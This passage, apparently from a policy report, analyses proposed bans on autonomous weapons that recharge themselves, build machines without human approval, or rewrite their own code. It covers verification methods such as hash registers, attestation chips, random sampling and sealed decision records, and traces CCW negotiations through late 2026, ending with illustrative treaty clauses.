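Inspectors checking the production ban could count what goes into a plant. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) points out that chips and robots depend on physical materials that people can count and track, whereas anyone can copy code at almost no cost. Suppose a plant has received 10,000 detonators, and staff have approved 90 batches of 100 drones, with one detonator each. The plant should have 1,000 detonators left. If it has only 800, it may have armed 200 drones without approval.

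Chemical weapons inspectors already compare declarations with trade and facility records, according to *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025). The START I nuclear treaty provided for permanent monitoring at specific facilities, as *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) notes. Similarly, a camera on the detonator store would show whether supervisors were present between inspections.

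*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes tracking robots and their components through financial data and occasional inspections. It rates inspections of military plants as highly feasible, with a timescale of two to four years, but says a lack of political will and the loss of privacy are probably large obstacles.

The most serious way to cheat would be to hide an entire plant. Early nuclear inspections concentrated on sites that states had declared and repeatedly missed undeclared ones, according to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023). Those weapons programmes were all discovered or abandoned before they produced a bomb, but a drone plant would be harder to catch in time because it can fit inside an ordinary warehouse and start production much sooner.

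Tracking parts sales might not reveal a hidden plant either. A plant making 1,000 quadcopters a day would need about 1.5 million motors a year. Ukraine plans to make 7 million drones in 2026, which would need 28 million motors if each drone had four. The hidden plant would add only about 5% to that demand, so auditors would need very accurate sales records to notice it. Detonators are easier to track because they have fewer civilian uses, although mines and quarries use many of them.

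A declared plant could violate the ban within minutes by removing the approval step from its software. It would gain little, because it would still make 1,000 drones a day and would save only the wages of a few inspectors. Slow detection is therefore less of a problem for this ban than for a ban on a decisive weapon. The exception is a plant that nobody controls any more. Its owners would need their own alarm so that they didn't have to wait for a treaty inspector.

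### A few lines of code

The ethicist Wendell Wallach wrote in *Toward a Ban on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, published in Communications of the ACM, that a lethal robot may differ from a non-lethal one by "little more than a few lines of code or a switch". A state could remove the difference before an inspection and restore it afterwards. The self-modification ban is even harder to check, because the permitted and forbidden weapons are both autonomous and may differ only in whether a learning routine is running.

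In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, a 2013 paper for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, Gubrud and Altmann accept that a state could secretly prepare an autonomous option for weapons it declares to be under human control. But they argue that powerful autonomous weapons would need extensive development and testing, which a state would struggle to conceal.

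This reply is convincing for swarms that have to practise together outdoors, but less so for online learning, which a few engineers could test in simulation on recorded footage. A secret programme is also more likely to be reported when more people know about it. If each person has a 0.5% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance of at least one report that year is 92% with 500 people (1 − 0.995⁵⁰⁰) and about 10% with 20.

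Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, consider whistleblower programmes ready to use because they need no new technology. How well the programmes would work is uncertain because it depends on how many people are involved and how loyal they are. An army that relied on self-modifying weapons in war would have to involve the soldiers who worked near them, among others.

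An army could break out of the ban in seconds if it can switch on a learning routine by radio. The physical switch proposed earlier, which someone must hold down while new software loads, would slow this down. At two minutes per drone, updating 10,000 drones would take 333 hours of work, but 100 soldiers could finish in under four hours. The switch would also slow an army that tried to restore the approved software before inspectors arrived.

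### Fingerprints for software

To check compliance with the self-modification ban, inspectors only need to know whether the software is still the version that people released. They don't need to work out what it will attack, which they can't do by reading a neural network's parameters. Methods for explaining how such networks work are not yet mature enough to provide conclusive evidence, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*.

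They can find out with a hash, a short fingerprint that a mathematical function computes from a file. Signed software also relies on hashes. In Mittelsteadt's example, the 39,808 words of the Book of Genesis become a string of 64 characters. Nobody can reconstruct the text from its hash, and with a good function it is practically impossible to make a different text with the same hash.

An army could register the hash of each update with a treaty body before loading the update onto any weapon. Inspectors would later choose a drone, compute the hash of its software and learned parameters, and look for that hash in the register. A missing hash would mean that the software or parameters had changed since release or had never been registered. The army would not have to show anyone the code.

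This would also make it hard to disguise self-modification as a series of approved updates. In the earlier example of 1,000 drones that learn separately, the army would have to register 30,000 versions a month instead of about four.

Hashes can show whether software has changed but not what it does, so they suit this ban better than a ban on autonomous weapons. But a cheat could hide altered parameters among a drone's maps, which inspectors would have to exclude from the hash because maps change legitimately. The drone might also learn only in working memory, so inspectors would need to check the running copy of the software as well as the stored one.

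Rivals could sometimes check compliance without inspectors. If an army captured ten drones of the same type and found ten different sets of parameters, it would have good evidence that the drones had learned separately. Kallenborn warns that military drones may encrypt their data or destroy themselves, so rivals would not always get this evidence.

### Hardware that reports its software

A drone that computes its own hash can lie. It could keep a clean copy of the approved software, report that copy's hash and run something else. Engineers try to prevent this with a security chip that holds a secret key nobody can read out:

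- When the drone starts, the chip hashes the software as it loads.
- The inspector sends the chip a random number.
- The chip signs the hash and the number together with its secret key.
- The inspector checks the signature with the matching public key. The new number prevents the drone from replaying an old answer.

Some AI chips already have features of this kind, but the country under inspection may have made the chips itself. Baker and colleagues list untrusted suppliers among the severe security problems. They conclude that cheaters will probably be able to get around both chip features and external monitoring devices until research makes substantial progress.

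Their proposals also concern thousands of AI chips that run for months. Devices that tap a data centre's network or measure its electricity could help monitor a large command program, but they would be of little use on a drone with one small processor.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) assessed 20 hardware mechanisms and found that those most needed for treaties were the least mature. It cites an estimate that chips that measure their own use would take 18 months to four years to develop and four more years to spread widely. If reporting chips for weapons took as long to develop and spread, and work began now, they would be widespread between 2032 and 2034.

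Ansari argues that such hardware should be tamper-evident, because making it completely tamper-proof against a state is unrealistic. Nuclear inspectors already put tamper-evident seals on containers of nuclear material. For drones, a treaty body could supply sealed reporting chips that rival countries had designed together, and inspectors could check the seals. Armies would still worry that a chip from outside contained a hidden transmitter or a way to disable the weapon.

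Mittelsteadt also suggests a device that regularly broadcasts the hash of a weapon's code. It would shorten the time cheating could go unnoticed, but a radio broadcast could reveal a drone's position. CNAS warns that a routine software update just before a conflict could set off an alarm, and other states might assume a breach of the agreement. Checking weapons at their bases is less ambitious but safer.

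### How many weapons to check

Inspectors can check a random sample instead of a whole fleet. Suppose 2% of the machines in a large fleet have altered software and inspectors choose 100 at random. Each machine has a 98% chance of being unaltered, so the chance of finding at least one altered machine is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. Checking 149 machines raises it to 95%. These figures barely change with the size of a large fleet, so the same sample size works for 10,000 drones or a million.

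| Share of fleet altered | 50 checked | 100 checked | 300 checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 2% | 64% | 87% | 99.8% |
| 0.2% | 10% | 18% | 45% |

Sampling is good at finding widespread cheating, which matters most under Nitze's standard, but poor at finding 20 altered drones in a fleet of 10,000. Inspectors must also choose for themselves which machines to check, using a complete register, because an army could otherwise keep the altered ones at another base.

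The calculation assumes that the check always recognises altered software. If it misses half the altered machines, at random, the chance of finding any of the 100 falls from 87% to 63%. A more likely failure is that the army has found one way to fool the check and used it on every altered machine. Inspectors could then examine all 10,000 drones and find nothing, so it makes sense to spend money on the reporting chip before hiring more inspectors.

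An unaltered drone can also fail the check because of a memory fault. If one in 1,000 does, there is about a 10% chance of at least one false alarm in 100 checks of unaltered drones. The treaty should therefore require a closer examination of any drone that fails before anyone declares a violation.

### Why armies hide their code

A weapon's software reveals its weaknesses. A rival who knows how a drone recognises tanks can design a decoy, and one who knows how it responds to jamming can build a better jammer.

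Mittelsteadt proposes that inspectors examine the subsystem that releases the weapon and trace where its commands come from, while the operating system and other sensitive parts stay closed. This approach would also suit the power ban's time limit, because inspectors could study the timer and the trigger circuit without seeing the target-recognition model. Mittelsteadt concedes that many existing weapons are too interconnected for this and would need redesigning.

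Even a register of hashes would reveal something, because the dates of the updates would show how quickly an army responds to new jamming. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) makes a similar point about AI laboratories, where a series of innocuous reports could reveal the pace of secret research. The treaty body could limit the leak by keeping the register private and telling other states only whether a drone's hash matched.

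Daley describes a vicious circle in which a state that fears spying restricts access, its rivals become less certain that it is complying, and they demand more access. How much doubt to accept is a political choice. In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to check a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Neither number came from a technical calculation, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, the kind that most needed inspections. A sampling formula can show that 100 checks leave a 13% chance of missing the altered drones, but governments have to decide whether to accept that risk.

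### Sealed records of human decisions

Gubrud and Altmann considered it virtually impossible to prove that a weapon's software contains no autonomous option. They therefore proposed checking each attack afterwards, to show that a person had chosen the target:

- The operator's console records what the operator saw, the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and codes identifying the operator and the commander.
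- The state keeps this record. A "glass box", whose hardware and software are open to inspection, stores the record's hash and the time of the command to fire.
- Another glass box on the weapon notes when it fires and receives the hash and time from the console. The command must come before the shot.
- Inspectors from a treaty body regularly collect the hashes, which contain no useful military information.
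- If the treaty body later questions an attack, the state hands over the record. The body computes its hash again and compares it with the one in its files.

In *Verification Is Possible* (2024), an updated account, Altmann suggests that the treaty body ask for records months after an attack, when they no longer affect the fighting. It could choose attacks at random or investigate suspicious ones, such as those involving a reaction too fast for a human. A weapon that explodes on its target would first send its data to the control station. Altmann thinks the extra cost would be negligible, but says researchers still need to study how states might cheat.

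The scheme doesn't directly serve any of the three bans, which cover weapons that attack without an operator's command. It could be adapted most easily to the production ban. The glass box would seal the approval of each batch instead of an order to fire, including the test results and the signer's name. Another box on the detonator store would record when the store was opened, which must be after the approval. A plant that released ten batches a day would create 3,650 records a year, and inspectors could ask for a random sample.

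The time stamps would also help to expose careless supervision. Ten approvals in one minute would show that nobody had looked at the test results. But a supervisor could wait an hour and approve without looking at them, so inspectors would still need to interview staff.

The daily renewals under the power ban's time limit could work the same way, with a sealed record of who renewed each weapon or dock. The scheme would be less useful for checking the self-modification ban. It could show that a named person released an update, but not that the weapon didn't change the updated code afterwards. Adding a hash of the weapon's software to the record of each attack would help, if the weapon reported the hash correctly.

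With a delay of several months, these records would rarely give the early warning Nitze wanted. They could still deter cheating, since a commander who skipped the approvals would not know which records the treaty body would request.

### Armed groups

Inspections would not reach armed groups, which don't sign treaties, declare factories or keep records for inspectors. Kallenborn notes that building a simple autonomous weapon takes only basic programming skills, and that hobbyists have built autonomous paintball turrets at home. Brundage and colleagues write that even the most successful bans, such as those on chemical and biological weapons, have not stopped terrorists.

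The power ban would be the easiest for an armed group to break, because solar panels are cheap and widely sold. A group with one good programmer could also let its drones learn in the field. An unsupervised factory would be harder for an armed group to run, and the group would have little reason to try, since a few people can assemble hundreds of drones by hand.

Wallach warned in Communications of the ACM that military strategists don't want to restrict their own options while bad actors remain unrestricted. This objection is weaker against the three bans than against a ban on all autonomous weapons. An army facing a hundred solar-powered ambush drones needs ways to find and destroy them, and fitting solar panels to its own drones would not help it do that.

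The bans could still reduce the danger from armed groups that capture or buy military drones. If a drone's firing circuit runs on a sealed cell that lasts three days, a group that steals 100 drones has three days to use them as designed. After that, it has to rebuild each one. A skilled group could do this, but it would need time, tools and someone willing to open a casing that contains explosives.

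## What do current law and negotiations say about the three capabilities?

No treaty in force mentions autonomous weapons that recharge themselves, build other machines or rewrite their own code. States came closest to addressing these capabilities in September 2026, when the CCW's expert group agreed on elements for a possible future instrument. The drafts behind that agreement covered learning, how long a weapon operates and switching it off, but not where a weapon gets its power or machines that build machines.

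### What weapons reviews already require

International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, applies to autonomous weapons even without a new treaty. Armies must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions to protect them, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains. These rules mostly concern attacks, so an army that obeys them may still recharge its drones from a power line or let a computer order more drones.

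Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. In a weapons review of a solar-powered ambush drone, a careful lawyer would ask whether it can still tell a soldier from a farmer after three months beside a road. The lawyer might insist on a time limit, but the solar panel itself would not be a reason to reject the drone.

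The review mostly doesn't cover production. Lawyers examine a type of weapon, and their approval applies to every unit built, regardless of how many are ordered or who orders them.

The duty also doesn't bind everyone. Türkiye is not a party to the protocol, and told the expert group that each state would conduct reviews under its own obligations, according to a UN transcript. The United States is not a party either, though the Pentagon has its own review rules in Directive 3000.09. Ukraine observed that some states outside the protocol have effective procedures while some parties have none, according to a UN (2026) transcript of the same week's talks. (Speech-recognition software produced these transcripts, so the exact words may differ from what delegates said.)

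Article 36 covers "new" weapons without stating how much change makes an old weapon new. The expert group tried to settle this in its working draft of December 2025, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), which asked states to review any modification with a "significant impact" on how a weapon finds and attacks targets, or on its expected effects. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, wanted to delete "significant" because it could permit too much. Britain preferred "material", a standard more familiar to the lawyers who review weapons. According to a UN (2026) transcript, the chair announced on 3 September 2026 that the text now used "material" throughout because words like "substantially" were too ambiguous.

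The choice of adjective matters little for a drone that retunes its target recognition every night. Someone has to test each update to find out whether its impact is material, and that testing is much of what a review involves. A state could also argue that only engineers "modify" a weapon, because the draft clause on reviews doesn't mention changes a weapon makes to itself.

### The elements of September 2026

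The expert group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. The agreement covered 128 countries, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). The report is not a treaty, and France reminded the other delegations that they had no mandate to negotiate one. The group's mandate was to formulate elements of an instrument without deciding whether it would be binding.

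The definition of an autonomous weapon would help drafters of the three bans. Hours before the adoption, the chair put on record that the definition depends on what a system "is capable of", whatever its designers intended. A self-charging drone whose operator approves every shot would therefore probably fall under the power ban if the autonomous software is already installed.

The definition has an exception for attacks on a specific group of targets. The chair said this means a group that the people planning or carrying out the attack have themselves identified, such as a particular formation. Drones sent against a column of six tanks that scouts have found would probably fall outside the definition, but drones sent to destroy any tank in a valley would fall inside it, because the drones determine which objects to attack.

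The December 2025 draft shows how the group approached the subjects of the three bans:

| Subject | What the December draft asked of states | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | Limit how long weapons operate, where, against what and how often they attack | The maximum time |
| Switching off | Ensure timely deactivation, a self-destruct or self-deactivation mechanism, or both | What happens if the off switch needs a radio link that fails |
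| Learning | Ensure that a weapon cannot significantly modify its mission parameters without human intervention | What counts as a mission parameter |
| Later changes | Review modifications with a significant impact | Whether a weapon's own changes count |
| Outside power | Nothing | Everything |
| Unsupervised production | Nothing | Everything |

The adopted wording differs in places from the December draft, so the draft is a more reliable guide to the subjects the group covered than to its final language. According to a UN transcript from the following week, Austria complained that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared. Türkiye commented on a paragraph about mission parameters on the last day, so the limit on learning very probably survived.

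Even in its December form, that limit would miss some dangerous changes. Suppose an officer orders a drone to attack tanks in an area of 25 square kilometres for six hours. In flight, the drone retunes its recognition model until a bus with a hot engine counts as a tank. The target type, area and time in the order are still the same, so a state could argue that the mission parameters never changed. Critics would reply that how a drone recognises a tank is itself a mission parameter. The draft partly supports them, because it mentions "real-time machine learning" as one way of modifying the parameters, but it doesn't define the term.

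The word "significantly" creates a second loophole. A drone that lowers the confidence it requires for an attack by half a percentage point a day makes no large change on any one day, but after 30 days the requirement has fallen from 95% to 80%. The self-modification ban covers changes of any size, so the first half-point reduction would violate it.

Türkiye interpreted the paragraph even more permissively, as allowing autonomous functions within mission parameters that a person had already authorised, "including for self-protection and navigation". That seems reasonable for avoiding a missile or flying around a hill. But under this interpretation, an order that authorised "adaptation to local conditions" could permit almost any learning.

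If the aim is to stop a runaway force, the provision on switching off has a more serious flaw. Its "and/or" lets a state choose between an off switch and a mechanism inside the weapon. A radio command satisfies the first option, but it fails when drones no longer receive or obey orders, which is the case that worries supporters of the bans. A timer that disarms the drone would work without a signal, so drafters with this aim should require both the switch and the internal mechanism.

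The draft's closest provision to the power ban is its limit on duration, a request that states restrict the scale of an operation so that the people responsible could anticipate and control the effects. A commander could decide that an ambush drone beside an empty mountain road meets this standard for six months. The power ban's daily time limit would prevent the commander from making that decision, or at least require him to repeat it every day.

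The group's December draft said that states "shall refrain" from manufacturing, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that no one could use lawfully. The chair removed a later version of this paragraph on 3 September. Some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, while he feared that "should" would weaken existing duties. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion. But the paragraph only restricted which weapons states make, so a command program that printed lawful drones without human approval would have complied with it.

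When the chair presented the adopted elements a week later, he listed a definition, the application of humanitarian law, human judgment and control, measures to reduce risk during a weapon's life, and accountability. He did not mention power supplies or machines that build machines.

### China's five traits

China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) took a different approach to learning. It divided autonomous weapons into acceptable and unacceptable ones, and suggested a legal ban on the unacceptable ones, modelled on the blinding-laser protocol. The ban would cover weapons with all five traits in the table below.

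Suppose an army launches a drone at 9:00 to hunt tanks. It learns in flight, and its operator can switch it off by radio. At 9:40 it attacks a bus that it would have ignored at launch. The operator sees the smoke and switches the drone off at 9:45.

| Trait | Meaning in China's paper | Does the drone have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Lethality | Enough explosive or other means to kill | Yes |
| Autonomy | No human intervention or control during the whole task | Yes, until 9:45 |
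| Impossibility of termination | No way to stop it once it has started | No |
| Indiscriminate killing | Kills regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets | No, it attacks only what it takes for a tank |
| Evolution | Learns by itself and expands its abilities beyond human expectations | Yes |

The drone's off switch alone exempts it from the ban. Even a drone that attacked everything it saw would be exempt if its operator could stop it, although existing law already forbids indiscriminate attacks. Few armies would want a weapon that nobody can stop and that kills indiscriminately, so they would give up very little by accepting a ban on weapons with all five traits.

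The drone wouldn't clearly qualify as acceptable either. China's paper requires acceptable weapons to stay under human control, be reliable, comply with humanitarian law, and let people suspend them at any time. An army could argue that the drone qualifies because it has an off switch, but a critic could cite the bus as evidence against it. The paper would let each country choose its own measures for acceptable weapons, so the army's own government would probably settle the argument.

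China's proposed ban would be much stronger if it were changed slightly to cover any weapon that was lethal, autonomous and able to evolve. An off switch would then no longer exempt the drone, and the rule would come close to the self-modification ban. It would still need a better definition of evolution, because an army could get around the phrase "exceeding human expectations" by claiming that it expected almost any change. China itself asked for more specific criteria on this point.

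The paper is much less encouraging for the power ban. It describes the main purpose of autonomy as reducing "dependence on human and external resources" in military operations, so that weapons can survive and adapt. The power ban would preserve that dependence. China also argues that autonomy outside the chain of steps that leads to killing raises no humanitarian concern, and gives reconnaissance drones as an example. A Chinese diplomat could say the same about an armed drone that recharges itself, since recharging does not itself kill anyone. But recharging lets the drone go on killing after its owners have lost control of it.

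### Software that "writes itself"

The 2023 appeal by the UN Secretary-General and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) went further than China. Its phrase about software that "writes itself" describes the training of any neural network, because a training program sets the parameters without a person choosing each one. Taken literally, the phrase covers a drone whose parameters engineers fixed and tested months before launch, but the self-modification ban would allow that drone.

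The ICRC's detailed position depends on a weapon's effects. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) urged states to keep a prohibition on using autonomous weapons when people cannot anticipate and limit the weapons' effects in an attack. It also urged them to keep requirements for predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability.

The ICRC's rule on effects and a ban on self-modification would prohibit different weapons. Suppose engineers trained a drone only on summer images and then fixed its parameters. If nobody knows what it will attack in snow, the ICRC's rule would forbid its use there, but the self-modification ban would not. Another drone might adjust one learned parameter for brightness, within limits that testers have shown to be safe. The ICRC's rule could allow it, while the self-modification ban would forbid it. Armies would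 find the ban easier to apply, because they would only have to establish whether the weapon changes itself. The ICRC's rule addresses the harm more directly, but under it a commander could more easily persuade himself that he knows what will happen.

A traceability requirement would restrict learning in practice. Britain told the expert group that traceability usually means being able to reconstruct an AI system's history, its data and the logic behind its outputs. A drone that learned in the field could meet that standard only if it recorded what it had learned from, and a drone that explodes on its target would have to transmit that record before impact. Britain also warned that none of these technical terms has a distinct legal meaning, and suggested referring only to explainability.

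The ICRC asked to add a prohibition on autonomous weapons that target people and a rule limiting other autonomous weapons to targeting objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. To illustrate the rule, it gave the example of a bus that has carried soldiers but returns to civilian use before a weapon strikes it.

The restriction to military objects would remove some of the danger of long endurance without limiting the power supply. A drone that waits beside a road for a month has more time to misjudge a bus than one that waits for an hour, but a tank remains a military object however long the drone waits. The restriction works only while the drone can recognise a tank correctly, so it would be much weaker if the drone could retune itself.

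### The two-year mandate of November 2026

The elements then went to the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, which met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), three campaign organisations asked governments for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol. The conference ended early on 21 November with a two-year mandate to develop an instrument. The expert group will also recommend its legal form, including whether it should be a binding protocol, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

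Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the mandate uses "develop". Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, citing the Swiss broadcaster RTS, reported that most countries supported a binding agreement while the United States and Russia opposed one. The CCW works by consensus, so the majority could not outvote them.

In September, Russia had said that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions, that autonomous weapons could reduce harm in war, and that each state should choose its own form of human control. It also called discussion in other forums counterproductive. The United States was less negative during drafting than its opposition to a treaty suggests. It proposed changes to the September text, and Britain praised its suggestion on the link between accountability and automation bias, people's tendency to trust a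 machine too much.

China welcomed the September report and supported developing rules further within the CCW, but did not commit to a treaty. Türkiye said the group's work should neither be a step towards a binding instrument nor form the basis for one.

On the other side, over 70 states had said by August that they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's text, including 66 parties to the CCW, just over half of the total (Stop Killer Robots, 2026). According to the ICRC, 163 states supported an October resolution in a UN General Assembly committee calling for negotiations on an instrument. Support for talks is therefore broad, but that doesn't mean these states agree on what an instrument should contain. Austria warned that another mandate limited to discussion would not resolve the outstanding issues.

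Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down" and warned that the delay would put civilians at risk.

Any binding rule is years away. The mandate runs until late 2028, and the blinding-laser protocol took almost three years to enter into force after states adopted it. At that pace, a protocol adopted as soon as the mandate ended would take effect in 2031. Cheap solar panels or learning routines could be common on drones well before then.

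### Three illustrative clauses

The mandate leaves time for states to propose additions. The clauses below are illustrations in the style of a CCW protocol, and no state or organisation has proposed them. They use "High Contracting Party", the CCW's term for a state that has joined.

A clause on power could read:

> 1. A High Contracting Party shall not use an autonomous weapon that can take energy from its surroundings, or from any source that persons have not provided for it.
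> 2. Each autonomous weapon shall disarm itself 24 hours after a named person last renewed its permission to operate.

Negotiators could add this clause to the measures on duration and switching off. The second paragraph would replace a general request to limit duration with a specific time limit, and would make self-deactivation compulsory. A ship's crew could comply by reauthorizing its defensive guns every morning.

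Russia would probably object that states should choose their own form of control, and China would probably say that the clause defeats the purpose of autonomy. Türkiye could argue that finding a charger is part of navigation. The United States might resist because its navy has already fired missiles from a boat that sails mainly on the wind. Drafters could reduce the opposition by starting with small armed drones, because armies have less need for these to draw outside power. They could also leave the number of hours in square brackets, as negotiators do with unsettled text, but a limit of several weeks would defeat much of the clause's purpose.

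A clause on production could read:

> A High Contracting Party shall ensure that no autonomous weapon, and no system that controls one, makes, arms or equips a machine until a named person has approved the model and quantity and released the batch. Equipping a machine includes loading targeting software onto it. This requirement does not apply to repairs that add no weapons to the force and fit no new warheads.

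No existing element fits this clause well. The best is the December draft's requirement for a responsible chain of command, because an officer who answers for what a drone force does should also answer for how large it becomes. Negotiators could instead revive the deleted paragraph on manufacture. The chair said its subject might return in future negotiations, and Austria and Brazil would probably welcome that.

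Many states could oppose the production clause. Türkiye has insisted that nothing in the September report should affect legitimate industrial activities. States that make drones in large numbers would worry about inspectors in their factories, the same worry that kept a production ban out of the blinding-laser protocol. Ukraine might have doubts too, because it is at war and depends on its drone makers. When the group debated the paragraph on manufacture, Ukraine asked whether it was meant to apply "under any circumstances", like the bans on weapons of mass destruction. Drafters of the production clause would have to answer the same question, and it makes sense to say yes, because approving a batch takes little time even in war.

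A clause on self-modification could read:

> 1. A High Contracting Party shall not use an autonomous weapon that can change its own code, learned parameters, goals, target lists or safety limits.
> 2. A High Contracting Party may develop and test changes in a closed environment that has no connection to live weapons or outside networks. No change shall leave that environment until a named person has approved it.

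This clause could replace the measure on mission parameters. It would remove the argument about whether retuning a recognition model changes the mission. Because it uses the word "can", it would also forbid a learning routine that an army has installed but not switched on. Abandoning the rule in a crisis would then take longer, since the army would have to load new software first.

Britain might ask to add its "material" test so that trivial changes don't break the rule. That test would fit better in the separate duty to review modifications, where people decide how closely to examine an update before they release it. Türkiye, which has said the report must not require states to hand over source code, might fear that the clause would lead to such demands. Registering a hash of the software would avoid that. The ICRC and Stop Killer Robots would have good reason to support the clause, and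 China could support it as a stricter response to its own concern about weapons that evolve. Russia and the United States would still have to drop their opposition to binding rules.

Of the three bans, the one on self-modification fits most easily into the existing text, because the expert group has already worked on a weaker version. It would be hard to verify, but that matters less in the CCW than in a nuclear treaty, since the CCW's protocol on blinding lasers has no inspections either. States could adopt the rule first and add technical checks as the hardware improves.
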